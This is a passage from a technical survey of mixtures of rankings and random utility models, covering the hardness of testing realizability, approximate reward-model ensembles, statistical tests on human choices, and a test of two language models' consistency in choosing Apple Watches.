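The problem doesn't become easy if the test may make mistakes on points within a small distance δ of the polytope's boundary. The proof by Chang and colleagues uses such a tolerant test, since the theorem from 1988 doesn't require exact answers.

The problem remains hard even with a fairly coarse tolerance. In the method of Lee and colleagues, the error in a separating plane is at most proportional to the cube root of δ, multiplied by fixed powers of the dimension and of R/r. For the linear ordering polytope, R/r is only d. If δ shrinks as a suitable fixed power of 1/m, the planes are accurate enough to find the smallest feedback arc set, though the method is randomised and has a small probability of error. *The Complexity of the Consistency and N-representability Problems for Quantum States* (2007) studies optimisation with these weaker tests, whose running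 time is polynomial in 1/δ.

If a reward ensemble's shares are at distance δ from the annotators' shares, the average squared error over all pairs is δ²/d. Suppose an algorithm could find an ensemble with an average squared error of at most ε for every realizable tournament, in time polynomial in both m and 1/ε. It would supply a tolerant test of the required accuracy, so no such algorithm can exist unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This does not rule out algorithms that are fast for each fixed ε but slow down sharply as ε shrinks.

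### Populations and samples

If every annotator in a population has a linear order, the population's shares are always realizable, but shares estimated from a sample can lie outside the polytope. How often this happens depends on how far the true shares are from the boundary. Suppose three true shares in a cycle are 0.6 each and a new sample of annotators judges each pair. The estimates violate a triangle inequality about 24% of the time with four annotators per pair, and less than 1% of the time with 100. But if the true shares are 2/3, which puts them exactly on the boundary, larger samples don't help. The estimates then violate a triangle inequality about 40% of the time with four annotators per pair and about 48% with 100, and the rate approaches 50% as the samples grow. An unrealizable estimate is therefore good evidence against consistent annotators only if the violation is larger than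 sampling error could explain.

### Comparisons that form no loop

The hardness proof assumes that the share for every pair is known. If annotators compare only some of the pairs for a prompt, the question is whether some mixture of rankings reproduces the shares for those pairs.

If we draw a line between each pair of responses that annotators compared and the lines form no closed loop, every list of shares is realizable. We can choose a direction for each line independently, placing a above b with probability p(a,b). The arrows cannot form a loop because the lines contain none, so some ranking agrees with all of them. Picking one such ranking for each random choice of directions gives a mixture with exactly the required shares.

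For example, suppose 90% of annotators prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, and nobody compared A with C. Choosing the order of each compared pair independently gives the ranking ABC a weight of 0.72, ACB 0.18, BAC 0.08 and CBA 0.02. CAB could replace ACB, because both rank A and C above B and there is no data on A against C.

We can also use fewer rankings by using the same random number u, between 0 and 1, for every pair and placing a above b whenever u is less than p(a,b). In the example, ABC then has a weight of 0.8, and ACB and CBA have 0.1 each.

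The same trick works for any number of prompts at once. If four annotators judged each pair in a dataset and no prompt has a loop of comparisons, four reward functions with weights of 1/4 reproduce every observed share. In each pair, we call one response a and the other b. If a received three of the four votes, the first three reward functions score a higher and the fourth scores b higher. If a is always the response with more votes, the first reward function matches every majority and the fourth matches every minority.

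The membership problem therefore does not arise when a dataset has only one or two comparisons per prompt, since these cannot form a loop, provided that the reward functions can order the responses to each prompt freely. An ensemble of reward functions can then be perfectly calibrated on the data, but it gives no guidance about prompts that nobody has judged.

If the compared pairs form a single loop of ℓ responses, the shares are realizable exactly when their sum around the loop is between 1 and ℓ − 1. For example, five shares of 0.8 around a loop of five responses are just realizable, because they sum to 4, the upper limit. The difficult cases require many overlapping loops.

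Real reward functions cannot order every prompt's responses freely, because the same parameters determine all the scores. If each reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, finding the weights that agree with the most comparisons is NP-hard, even with one comparison per prompt. By the equivalence of membership and optimisation, it is also NP-hard in general to decide whether a mixture of such reward functions can reproduce the observed shares exactly.

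## 2022 to 2026: approximate mixtures that can be computed

Recognising a mixture of rankings is hard because the shares have to match exactly or almost exactly. If developers accept a fixed average error, a short mixture always exists for a population of consistent annotators, and an algorithm can find one. Its running time grows polynomially with the number of responses but rises steeply as the permitted error shrinks.

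### A random panel of annotators

Suppose we draw k annotators at random, allowing repeats, and give each one's reward function a weight of 1/k. For any pair, the number of drawn annotators who prefer a to b has a binomial distribution with mean k·p(a,b) and variance k·p(a,b)·(1 − p(a,b)). Dividing by k gives the ensemble's share, whose expected squared error is

p(a,b)·(1 − p(a,b))/k ≤ 1/(4k),

because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2. The bound holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over all pairs and prompts. At least one panel must do as well as the average panel, so Halpern and colleagues conclude that some ensemble of k reward functions has an average squared error of at most 1/(4k).

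With 25 reward functions, the average squared error is at most 0.01, however many responses or prompts there are. This corresponds to a typical error of ten percentage points. Reducing that to one percentage point takes 2,500 reward functions under the same bound, and an exact match can require tens of thousands.

The best panel can be much better than the average one. In the 60/40 population from earlier sections, a panel of five random annotators has an expected error of 0.032. About 35% of such panels contain three people with the ranking ABC and two with BCA, and these panels have no error.

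The bound is an average over pairs, so a few pairs can still be far off. Getting every pair within ten percentage points takes more annotators, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the number of responses. By Hoeffding's inequality, some panel of 461 annotators achieves this for 100 responses, and some panel of 691 does for 1,000 responses.

The argument proves that a good ensemble exists, but it does so by sampling annotators, each with a preference on every pair. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers never observe annotators' reward functions, only partial information about pairs. A developer could recruit 25 people and train a reward function on each person's labels, but each person would have to label enough pairs to train one. A developer who has only anonymous shares for each pair needs another way to find the rankings.

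### Minimising the average error

*RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2022) gave a polynomial-time algorithm that uses only the shares. It finds a mixture whose average absolute error, |q(a,b) − p(a,b)| averaged over all pairs, is within any fixed δ of the smallest possible. For realizable shares, the smallest possible error is zero. The average squared error is never larger than the average absolute error, so the mixture is then δ-pairwise calibrated for a prompt on which all pairs are equally common.

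The problem is a linear program with an unknown weight for each of the m! rankings. Its dual, an equivalent program in which unknowns and constraints change places, has an unknown weight between −1/N and 1/N for each of the N = m(m−1)/2 pairs. A tournament's score is the sum of its shares, each multiplied by the weight of its pair. The smallest possible average error equals the largest amount, over all choices of pair weights, by which the given tournament's score can exceed the highest score of any ranking.

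If each pair in the impossible cycle, where all three shares are 1, has a weight of 1/3, the tournament scores 1 and the best ranking scores 2/3, so no mixture has an average error below 1/3. The six-response tournament that satisfies all triangle inequalities is much closer to being realizable. Its shares for the nine preferences in the fence inequality add up to 7.5, and a ranking can satisfy at most seven of those preferences. With weights of 1/15, the gap is 1/30. The mixture described earlier, which lowers the six unanimous shares to 11/12, has this average error, so it is optimal.

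The algorithm solves the dual with the ellipsoid method, which was also the central tool in the hardness proof. At each step, it has to find a ranking that scores highly under the current weights. Finding the best one is NP-hard, but no weight exceeds 1/N, so an approximation algorithm for dense graphs gets close enough. Almanza and colleagues use one by Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan from 1999. The main algorithm then solves the original linear program using only the polynomially many rankings it found.

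Apart from constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, each search for a ranking takes

m/δ⁴ + 2^(1/δ²)

steps. The second term doesn't depend on m, but for δ = 0.1 it is about 10³⁰. The error can also shrink as m grows without making the time more than polynomial, but only about as fast as 1/(log m)^0.49. For a million responses, (log m)^0.49 is still only 3.6.

Chang and colleagues showed in 2026 that finding the nearest realizable point is NP-hard. The algorithm doesn't contradict this, because it only comes within δ of the smallest error.

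The method doesn't work for minimising the largest error on any pair. The dual can then put all its weight on a few pairs, which form a sparse graph, where an approximation suited to dense graphs is useless. Almanza and colleagues prove that, for some fixed error, even the approximate search for a ranking is NP-hard in this case. Their proof applies the reduction from vertex cover to graphs in which every node has only a few neighbours.

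### Adding one ranking at a time

The ellipsoid method is too slow in practice, so Almanza and colleagues also wrote a program that builds the mixture one ranking at a time. It starts with one ranking and solves the linear program using only the rankings it has so far. The solution includes weights on the pairs that show where the mixture could improve. A local search from random starting points then looks for a ranking that scores highly under these weights. The program adds this ranking and repeats until it finds no further improvement. The program is not guaranteed to finish in polynomial time. Exact tests of random utility use a similar loop, called column generation.

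The same idea is easy to work through by hand with squared error. The table uses the shares from Condorcet's cycle, 2/3 each for A over B, B over C and C over A. Each step adds the ranking that scores highest when the remaining errors are used as weights, then refits the mixture weights of all the rankings.

| Ranking added | Weights after refitting | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | ABC 1 | 0.222 |
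| CBA | ABC 5/9, CBA 4/9 | 0.025 |
| BCA | ABC 1/2, CBA 1/3, BCA 1/6 | 0.019 |
| CAB | ABC 1/3, BCA 1/3, CAB 1/3, CBA 0 | 0 |

Nobody in the population holds the second ranking, CBA. It reduces the error at first, but its weight falls to zero once the right rankings are available. Without refitting, CBA would keep its weight and the error would fall more slowly.

A short proof shows how fast the error falls for any realizable tournament, even if all the rankings have equal weights. Let q be the shares after k rankings, let e = p − q be the remaining error on each pair, and let x be 1 or 0 according to how the next ranking orders the pair. After adding that ranking, the error on the pair is

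(k·e + (p − x))/(k + 1).

Squaring the numerator gives k²e² + 2k·e·(p − x) + (p − x)². The middle terms sum to at most zero over all pairs, because p is an average of rankings and can't score higher than the best one. The last term is at most 1. If E(k) is the average squared error after k rankings, then

(k + 1)²·E(k + 1) ≤ k²·E(k) + 1.

Since E(1) is at most 1, E(k) is at most 1/k, so a hundred rankings are enough to bring the error down to 0.01. This is four times as many as the random panel needs, but the method never requires any annotator's full ranking.

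The score of the ranking added at each step can fall short of the best by up to δ per pair, and the same calculation then gives E(k) ≤ 1/k + δ. With δ = 0.005, 200 rankings reach an error of 0.01. Every pair's weight is between −1 and 1, so the older algorithms for dense comparisons can find such a ranking in polynomial time for any fixed δ. For realizable shares, this gives a polynomial-time method that avoids the ellipsoid method.

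### Results on real tournaments

On tournaments from real data, the gradual program of Almanza and colleagues reproduced the shares from elections exactly, and its largest average error on any tournament was about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. When every voter ranks every candidate, an exact mixture is certain to exist, so success on such data shows only that the program can find one.

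One tournament, with 35 players, was not exactly realizable. An exact search took less than a minute, because only 28 of the players had any weight in the dual solution, and it confirmed that the program had found the smallest possible error. For another, with 100 items, an exact search would have taken around 10³² steps, so it is unknown whether a better mixture exists. Almanza and colleagues also found that mixtures of only ten rankings could come close to the shares.

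Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates*, extended the algorithm to choices from larger sets. The input is the fraction of people who choose each response from every set of s responses. The ranking search becomes a generalised feedback arc set problem in which the penalty for each set depends on which member ranks first. For any fixed error, the running time is at most m raised to a constant multiple of s.

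The paper tests a gradual program like the earlier one on eight datasets: rankings of sushi, choices of transport to work and to the shops, and ballots from five elections, here called A5 to A81. Each error in the table is the sum of absolute errors over the members of a set, averaged over all sets. Half of this sum is the fraction of choices that the mixture assigns to the wrong option.

| Dataset | Options | Rankings used for pairs | Error on pairs | Error on sets of five | Proven minimum for sets of five |
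|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 10 | 46 | 0 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| Travel to work | 6 | 16 | 0 | 0.0035 | 0.0035 |
| Travel to shops | 8 | 29 | 0 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| A5 | 16 | 121 | 0 | 0.0207 | 0.0078 |
| A9 | 12 | 67 | 0 | 0.0080 | 0 |
| A17 | 13 | 79 | 0 | 0.0281 | 0.0253 |
| A48 | 10 | 46 | 0 | 0.0224 | 0.0208 |
| A81 | 11 | 56 | 0 | 0.0535 | 0.0521 |

All eight sets of pairwise shares are realizable, and in each case the program used exactly m(m−1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is Carathéodory's limit. For most of the elections, however, no mixture fits the sets of five exactly. Each ballot is a consistent ranking, but some ballots leave out candidates, so different voters contribute to different sets, and the sets together can be inconsistent with any single population. Different voters also contribute to different pairs, but the pairwise shares are a much weaker test and revealed no inconsistency.

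A mixture that fits the observed choices perfectly doesn't necessarily predict new ones better. Chierichetti and colleagues held back a fifth of the choices and predicted them from the rest. On pairs, the mixture had the same error as the raw training shares, to three decimal places, in six of seven datasets, and slightly more error in the seventh. A mixture that exactly matches the observed shares also matches their sampling errors. For sets of five, the mixture predicted better than the raw shares in all seven datasets, but a standard classifier did about as well as the mixture.

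A mixture also can't fill in every missing comparison. If everyone ranks the same two responses last, both lose to every other response, and only a direct comparison shows which of the two people prefer. Chierichetti and colleagues use this argument, for sets of any size, to prove that an algorithm that chooses its questions in advance must ask about a constant fraction of the sets to predict all of them well.

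### Training reward functions on the remaining error

For language models, the reward functions must also score responses to new prompts, so Halpern and colleagues add trained reward models, rather than rankings, one at a time. This general technique is called forward stagewise additive modelling.

The first model learns to predict the observed vote shares, including split votes. Each later model learns from the remaining error

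e(a,b) = p(a,b) − q(a,b),

where q comes from the ensemble so far. Training adjusts its reward function r to minimise the average of

(e(a,b) − σ(r(a) − r(b)))².

The function σ is a smooth substitute for the model's vote of 0 or 1, because training by small adjustments doesn't work on a vote that jumps between the two values. After adding the model, the method keeps all the reward functions fixed and chooses new weights for them. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of models.

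This procedure has no guarantee like the 1/k bound. A trained model may not be close to the best possible one, and the formula depends on which response comes first in the data. Suppose 25% of annotators prefer a to b, and no model in the ensemble so far scores a above b. The remaining error for a over b is 0.25, so the next model should score a higher. But a model that meets the target σ(r(a) − r(b)) = 0.25 scores b higher. If b comes first in the data, the target is −0.25 and the new model correctly scores a higher. Including every pair in both orders removes the dependence on order, because the two targets then combine to 1/2 plus the remaining error.

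### Eight reward models on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward models on each of four datasets, starting from versions of Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. The annotators in one dataset, PersonalLLM, are ten existing reward models, so only the other three contain human votes.

They compared each ensemble's error with the lowest error any single deterministic reward function could have. Such a function gives a share of 0 or 1 for every pair, so its squared error is at least the square of the minority's share. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had a lower error than this minimum, and the gains diminished at around six models. They claim this for all four datasets in a figure caption, but only "in many cases" in the main text.

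The floor is a weak baseline because a single model that predicts probabilities can go below it. With two responses, a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)) predicts a share of p exactly. Even predicting 1/2 for every pair goes below the floor whenever the average majority share is below 75%. If the majority's share on a pair is s, the floor is (1 − s)² and the error of predicting 1/2 is (s − 1/2)², so the floor minus the error is 3/4 − s.

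| Dataset | Pairs | Annotators per pair | Average majority share | Floor minus error of predicting 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.12 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | −0.09 |

An ensemble of two equally weighted reward functions that disagree on every pair always gives a share of 1/2. If the held-out pairs resemble the rest, this uninformative ensemble would beat the floor on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Beating the floor on the Reddit summaries is better evidence that the models learned something about people's preferences.

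The floor is calculated as if the single model picked the observed majority on every held-out pair, which in one respect favors that model. A single deterministic function also yields only one policy, while an ensemble is meant to provide several. But the natural comparison for testing whether several reward functions predict disagreement better than one is a single model that outputs probabilities. The first model in each ensemble already learns to output probabilities, which the method then reduces to votes.

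To check whether the models differ, Halpern and colleagues generated 100 responses to each of 50 new prompts and had every model in each ensemble rank them. The rankings were only loosely correlated, with the highest correlations in the Reddit ensemble. In hand-picked examples, the models' top choices differed mainly in tone, length and emphasis. For a prompt asking whether the Bible is based on facts, one model ranked a single plain sentence first, while others ranked longer answers about faith or history first, and all of these answers were cautious. The models are therefore not copies of each other, but separately trained models can also differ by chance, so the result doesn't show that they represent real differences between annotators. The responses all came from one language model, and Halpern and colleagues did not train a separate policy on each reward function.

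### Removing outliers

An ensemble could match the shares and still contain a reward function whose preferences most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues measure this with a disagreement score Φ, the probability that a reward function disagrees with a random annotator about a random pair. They call a reward function an outlier if its score exceeds

β·Φmin + (β + 1)·√ε,

where Φmin is the lowest score any reward function can have, ε is the ensemble's average squared error and β is a number of at least 2. Their theorem limits the outliers' total weight to 1/(β − 1). Removing them, and possibly some others, leaves an error of at most

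(√ε + 1/(β − 1))².

The proof compares every member with a central reward function, one that disagrees as little as possible with the ensemble. By Markov's inequality, members many times further from this centre than the average member can hold only a small part of the total weight. Finding the members to remove only requires comparing each one with the ensemble, so it takes no more human data.

For ε = 0.01 and β = 5, the outliers have at most a quarter of the weight, and the error after removal is at most 0.1225. This bound is a large increase, and it is higher than the error of the best single reward function for the 60/40 population, which is about 0.107.

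With the same numbers, an outlier's rate of disagreement with annotators has to exceed 5Φmin + 0.6. No rate can exceed 1, so outliers are impossible once Φmin reaches 0.08. On each pair, every reward function disagrees with at least the minority's share of annotators, so the majority shares in the table imply that Φmin is at least 0.16 for the Reddit summaries and 0.37 for MultiPref. Therefore, if β is 5 and the ensemble's error is 0.01, the theorem removes nothing from the ensemble on any of the four datasets.

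Choosing another β doesn't help much when people disagree often. On MultiPref, even for a perfect ensemble, an outlier is possible only if β is below 2.7, and the theorem's upper bound on the error after removal is then above 0.34. Predicting 1/2 for every pair guarantees an average squared error of at most 0.25. The theorem is more useful for populations that agree on nearly everything, where a reward function can disagree with people far more often than necessary.

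### From observed votes to new prompts

Even a perfect ensemble has some error on the data, because the observed shares contain sampling error. With n annotators per pair, this adds the average of p(a,b)·(1 − p(a,b))/n to the expected squared error, where p(a,b) is the true share. For a true share of 2/3 and four annotators, it adds about 0.056, far more than the target of 0.01. The amount is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't change which one is best on average. If q(a,b) is the observed share, the average of q(a,b)·(1 − q(a,b))/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of this amount and can be subtracted from the measured error.

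Halpern and colleagues also prove that, with enough randomly drawn pairs, every ensemble of k reward functions has an observed error close to its error on new prompts plus this sampling noise. The number of pairs needed grows roughly in proportion to k and to the complexity of the reward functions. If each reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the complexity is at most the number of features.

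For eight reward functions with 1,000 features each, the bound requires about 2.6 billion pairs to guarantee an estimate of the squared error to within 0.1. The largest of the four datasets has about 263,000 pairs, and the experiments adjusted all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model, which makes the reward functions far more complex than in this example. The evidence that these ensembles work on new prompts therefore comes from the held-out tests.

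## 2011 to 2026: exact tests on people and on language models

An approximate mixture may be good enough for training reward functions, but finding out whether people choose from consistent rankings requires an exact test that allows for sampling error. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, ran such a test separately on each of 18 students, so the mixture describes how one person's ranking varies from moment to moment.

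### Eighteen students and fifteen gambles

Each student saw two gambles at a time and had to choose one. The gambles came in three sets of five. The first set used updated prizes from a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. In the second set, every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, which makes the trade-off between prize and probability harder. The third set offered gift certificates for sandwiches, film rentals, coffee, paperbacks and music CDs.

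Five gambles make ten pairs, and each student judged every pair 20 times. Other gambles came in between to keep students from repeating remembered answers. Each student made 818 choices, including practice, and at the end played one of their chosen gambles for real.

Tversky counted people as inconsistent if the majorities of their repeated choices formed a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues object that someone who switches between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produces such a cycle while having a consistent ranking at every moment. Some inconsistent choices also pass Tversky's standard. If someone chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and A over C only 70%, there is no cycle. But the triangle inequality requires at least 80% for A over C, so no mixture of rankings can produce these choices.

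With five options, the triangle inequalities are a complete test of whether choices come from a mixture of rankings. The 18 students and three sets of gambles give 54 data sets. In the paper's results table, 36 satisfy every triangle inequality, although the text gives the number as 23. Five students satisfied every inequality in all three sets. Of the 18 data sets with violations, only two deviated by more than sampling error could plausibly explain, and both came from the same student. At the usual 5% level, 54 tests would produce up to about three false alarms even if everyone always chose from a ranking.

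Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed older data, including Tversky's from eight volunteers he had selected out of 18 because they seemed prone to cycles. Six of the eight violated some triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly. They also reanalysed 107 data sets that pool the choices of many participants, which is closer to the situation with annotators. Twelve of these violated the model, four of them significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues give the pooled results less weight because in some of the studies the same people judged several pairs in a row, so their answers may not have been independent.

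### Sampling error at the boundary

The test divides the probability of the data under the observed proportions by their probability under the best-fitting realizable shares. Twice the logarithm of this ratio is called G², which is zero when the observed proportions are realizable.

Here, G² does not follow the chi-square distribution that statisticians usually compare it with. If the true shares lie on a flat face of the polytope, G² is exactly zero for about half of all large samples and follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for the other half. Where several faces meet, the distribution mixes more components, with weights that depend on the shape of the polytope at that point. In 2009, Davis-Stober published a method for calculating these weights.

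Counting violations cannot replace this calculation. One of Tversky's students violated six of the 20 triangle inequalities, with a p-value of 0.34, which means that a student who fits the model could show at least this much misfit about a third of the time. Another student violated only one, with a p-value of 0.20. The six violations were so small that together they are weaker evidence against the model than the single one.

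To find out how often the test detects real violations, Regenwetter and colleagues drew 1,000 unrealizable sets of shares at random and simulated 20 answers per pair. The test rejected the model for 76.6% of the sets. But random shares are often far from the polytope, and slight violations are much harder to detect. If the three true shares in a cycle are each 0.7, just above the limit of 2/3, a test on those three pairs would reject the model only about one time in seven.

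Passing the test doesn't prove that someone has consistent preferences either. Suppose a person's preferences form the loop A over B, B over C and C over A half the time, and the reverse loop the other half. They choose each option in every pair 50% of the time, which is realizable, although they never have a ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, but consider their model simpler.

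### Distance to the polytope

With eight or more options, nobody has a complete list of inequalities, so the test needs another measure of misfit. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, Kitamura and Stoye (2016) use the squared distance from the observed shares to the nearest realizable ones, multiplied by the number of observations. They developed this statistic to test whether a population of rational consumers could have made a set of observed purchases.

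Researchers use a bootstrap to judge whether a distance is too large to be due to chance. They draw many artificial samples from the data and measure how much the distance varies among them. An ordinary bootstrap is unreliable when the true shares are on the polytope's boundary. Kitamura and Stoye therefore give every possible ranking a small minimum weight, which moves the estimated shares slightly inside the polytope, and centre the artificial samples there.

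This requires a list of all the rankings. Smeulders (2018) showed in *Column Generation Algorithms for Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* that a subset is enough if no facet contains every ranking in the subset. For pairwise shares, one ranking and its reverse are enough. Their average is the even split, which is strictly inside the polytope, so they cannot both lie on the same facet.

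Chang and colleagues use a different bootstrap, by Hong and Li. It multiplies each artificial sample's deviation from the data by n^(1/6), where n is the sample size, and measures how much the distance changes. For 2,000 observations, the factor is about 3.5. With 10,000 artificial samples, the computer must solve the nearest-point problem 10,001 times.

### Adding rankings until none helps

Listing all the rankings, the brute-force approach from the first section, becomes impractical at around 13 alternatives. For 14, the list would take up almost a terabyte.

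Column generation avoids this by adding one ranking at a time, like the gradual programs in the previous section. Let p be the observed shares and v the nearest mixture of the rankings found so far. The differences s = p − v act as weights on the pairs, and any ranking or mixture q has the score s·q, the sum of its shares multiplied by these weights. If some ranking scores higher than v, adding it brings the mixture closer to p. If none does, v is the nearest point in the whole polytope, because for every realizable q

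|p − q|² = |p − v|² − 2s·(q − v) + |q − v|².

The middle term cannot reduce the total when no q scores higher than v, and the last term is never negative. The formula also gives a lower bound before the search is finished, because if the best ranking scores c more than v, the true squared distance is at least |p − v|² − 2c.

No mixture of rankings can produce a cycle in which A over B, B over C and C over A each have a share of 0.9. If the search starts with the rankings ABC and BCA, the nearest mixture gives each a weight of 1/2 and produces shares of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. Subtracting these from the cycle's shares leaves differences of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.4, so the squared distance is 0.33. The mixture scores 0.3, but the ranking CAB scores 0.8, so the method adds it. The nearest mixture now weights all three rankings equally and produces shares of 2/3. All three differences are 0.233, and no ranking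 scores higher than the mixture, so the search stops with a squared distance of about 0.163.

Each search for a ranking is a linear ordering problem, which is NP-hard. Smeulders points out that most steps need only some ranking that scores higher than v, which a fast heuristic can find. The final step needs an exact search to confirm that no such ranking exists. A 2018 paper by Smeulders and co-authors used the same approach for rankings but measured distance by the sum of absolute differences. In a 2021 paper on consumer data, he and his co-authors formulated the exact search as an integer program, which takes up most of the running time.

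### A ranking as a path

Chang and colleagues replaced the integer program with a search for a path through a graph of sets of responses. Each path starts at the empty set and adds one response at a time, from worst to best, until the set contains all of them. The ranking ABC is the path from the empty set to {C}, then {B, C}, then {A, B, C}. For three responses, the graph has eight sets and 12 arrows, and its six paths are the six rankings.

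An arrow that adds a response to a set ranks it above everything already there, so the arrow's score is the sum of the weights for those preferences. The order of the responses already in the set does not affect later scores, so it is enough to store the best path to each set.

The table shows the search in the example, where the weights are 0.4 for A over B, −0.1 for B over C, 0.4 for C over A and 0 for the opposite preferences. Sets with a single response have a score of 0.

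| Set | Score if A comes last | Score if B comes last | Score if C comes last | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |
| {A, C} | 0 | – | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {B, C} | – | −0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.8 |

The best path to the full set adds C to {A, B}, and the best path to {A, B} adds A to {B}, so the ranking is CAB. Reversing the signs of all the scores turns this into a shortest-path problem.

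For m responses, there are 2^m sets and m·2^(m−1) arrows. With 25 responses, that is about 34 million sets and 419 million arrows, compared with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ rankings. The calculation for each set depends only on sets with one fewer response, so a graphics processor can handle all sets of the same size in parallel. With 35 alternatives, one search takes about 7 seconds, while the integer program takes about 2,067 seconds.

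A mixture sends each ranking's weight as flow along that ranking's path, and p(a,b) is the total flow through the arrows that add a to a set containing b. *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* had already proposed describing the polytope by flows instead of facets. For eight responses, the flow description needs 1,024 inequalities, one per arrow, instead of hundreds of millions of facets.

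Chang and colleagues timed the path method on simulated data for all pairs. The table compares the time it took to find the distance with the time taken by the faster of two earlier versions of column generation. The first set of shares is random, and the second lies halfway between those shares and an even split.

| Alternatives | Shares | Path method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | random | 0.3 seconds | 2 minutes |
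| 25 | halfway | 0.8 seconds | 43 seconds |
| 30 | random | 15 seconds | 58 minutes |
| 30 | halfway | 51 seconds | 1.8 hours |
| 35 | random | 12 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 35 | halfway | 2 hours | more than 7 days |

A single violated triangle inequality is enough to show that randomly generated shares do not come from a mixture of rankings, but measuring how far they are from one requires finding the nearest mixture. The path method ran on a desktop computer with a graphics processor, while the earlier methods ran on 24 processor cores of a cluster, so some of the difference in running time comes from the hardware.

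The largest real example is a pilot study by Dean and co-authors on choice overload, the tendency to fall back on a default when there are many options. Its 301 menus offer the default with each of 24 options, with each pair of them, and with all 24. Testing the model using 10,000 artificial samples took 57 hours with the best earlier method and about 25 minutes with the path method. The test did not reject the model (p = 0.139).

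Testing many alternatives together may make a violation easier to detect. In 1,000 random subsets of 12 options plus the default, the median p-value was 0.42. For the full set, the p-value was 0.14, excluding the menu of all 25 to make the comparison fair.

The path method can handle up to 35 alternatives with 32 gigabytes of graphics memory, and each further alternative doubles the number of sets. The integer program doesn't have this memory limit but can take more than a week with 35 alternatives. Because the problem is NP-hard, we should expect every exact method to run out of memory or time at some size.

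### Choices from every subset

The test becomes simpler if people choose from every possible menu as well as from pairs. Let p(x,D) be the share who choose x from the menu D. The Block–Marschak inequalities require, for every menu D and every x in it, that

the sum of (−1)^(|E| − |D|) · p(x,E) over all menus E that contain D ≥ 0.

The left side is the share of people who rank x above everything else in D but below everything outside D. For three responses, one of the inequalities is

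p(A,{A,B}) − p(A,{A,B,C}) ≥ 0,

where the left side is the weight of the ranking CAB. If half of the people choose A over B, but 60% choose A when C is also available, the weight of CAB would have to be −10%. No mixture of rankings allows an option to become more popular when the menu gets longer.

Block and Marschak showed that these conditions are necessary, and Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that they are also sufficient. Samuel Fiorini's later proof uses the same graph of sets. The left side of each inequality is the flow through the arrow that adds x to the rest of D. If no value is negative, the values form a flow from the empty set to the full set. Any such flow splits into weighted paths. Each path is a ranking, and its weight is that ranking's share of the required mixture.

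There are m·2^(m−1) inequalities, or 5,120 for ten responses. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because a complete set of choices contains just as many numbers, so checking the inequalities takes time polynomial in the length of the data. If only the pairwise choices are available, the shares for all larger menus become unknowns. The number of unknowns grows exponentially with m, while the data grow only like m².

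Chang and colleagues use the inequalities when the data cover many menus but not all. Their second algorithm alternates between fitting the observed shares and enforcing the inequalities until the two results agree. The inequalities' regular structure allows a recursive shortcut similar to the fast Fourier transform. Intermediate results can violate some inequalities, so a repair step works backwards through the graph to turn these results into a valid flow. This gives upper and lower bounds on the distance. The algorithm needs more memory than the path method and handles up to 24 alternatives in 32 gigabytes.

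### Two language models choose a watch

Chang and colleagues applied this second algorithm to choices that GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash made among 18 Apple Watches. They used 8,807 menus: all 153 pairs, all 816 sets of three and a random 3% of the menus of each larger size. Each model chose from every menu 2,000 times, with the watches in a new random order each time, for about 17.6 million choices per model.

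Under the prompt, the model must choose a watch for itself, with its own money, and not as an assistant or adviser. It may not declare a tie, ask a question or refuse, and must reply with only the number of its choice. In the sample menu, a 46 mm Series 11 in black costs $329 and a 42 mm one in rose gold costs $299. The sample reply is the number of the black watch.

| Model | Distance | 95% confidence interval | p-value | Computing time |
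|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 13.390 | 11.942 to 14.836 | 0.000 | 110 seconds |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.221 | 5.453 to 8.988 | 0.000 | 131 seconds |

The test rejects the mixture model for both. The earlier methods did not finish within 24 hours for either model. The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the distances is significant at the 10% level.

The distances combine the errors on all 8,807 menus. The error on a typical menu is about 0.14 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.08 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a menu of two watches, errors of that size would put the shares about ten and five percentage points, respectively, from the nearest realizable ones.

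Chang and colleagues measure departure from rationality by the distance, and by this measure DeepSeek V4 Flash does better. But its smaller distance could also mean that its answers are more random. A model that chose entirely at random would have a distance of zero, because giving all rankings equal weight produces equal shares on every menu. The widths of the confidence intervals imply that two replies to the same menu differed roughly 47% of the time for GPT-6 Luna and 70% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

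### What a rejection means

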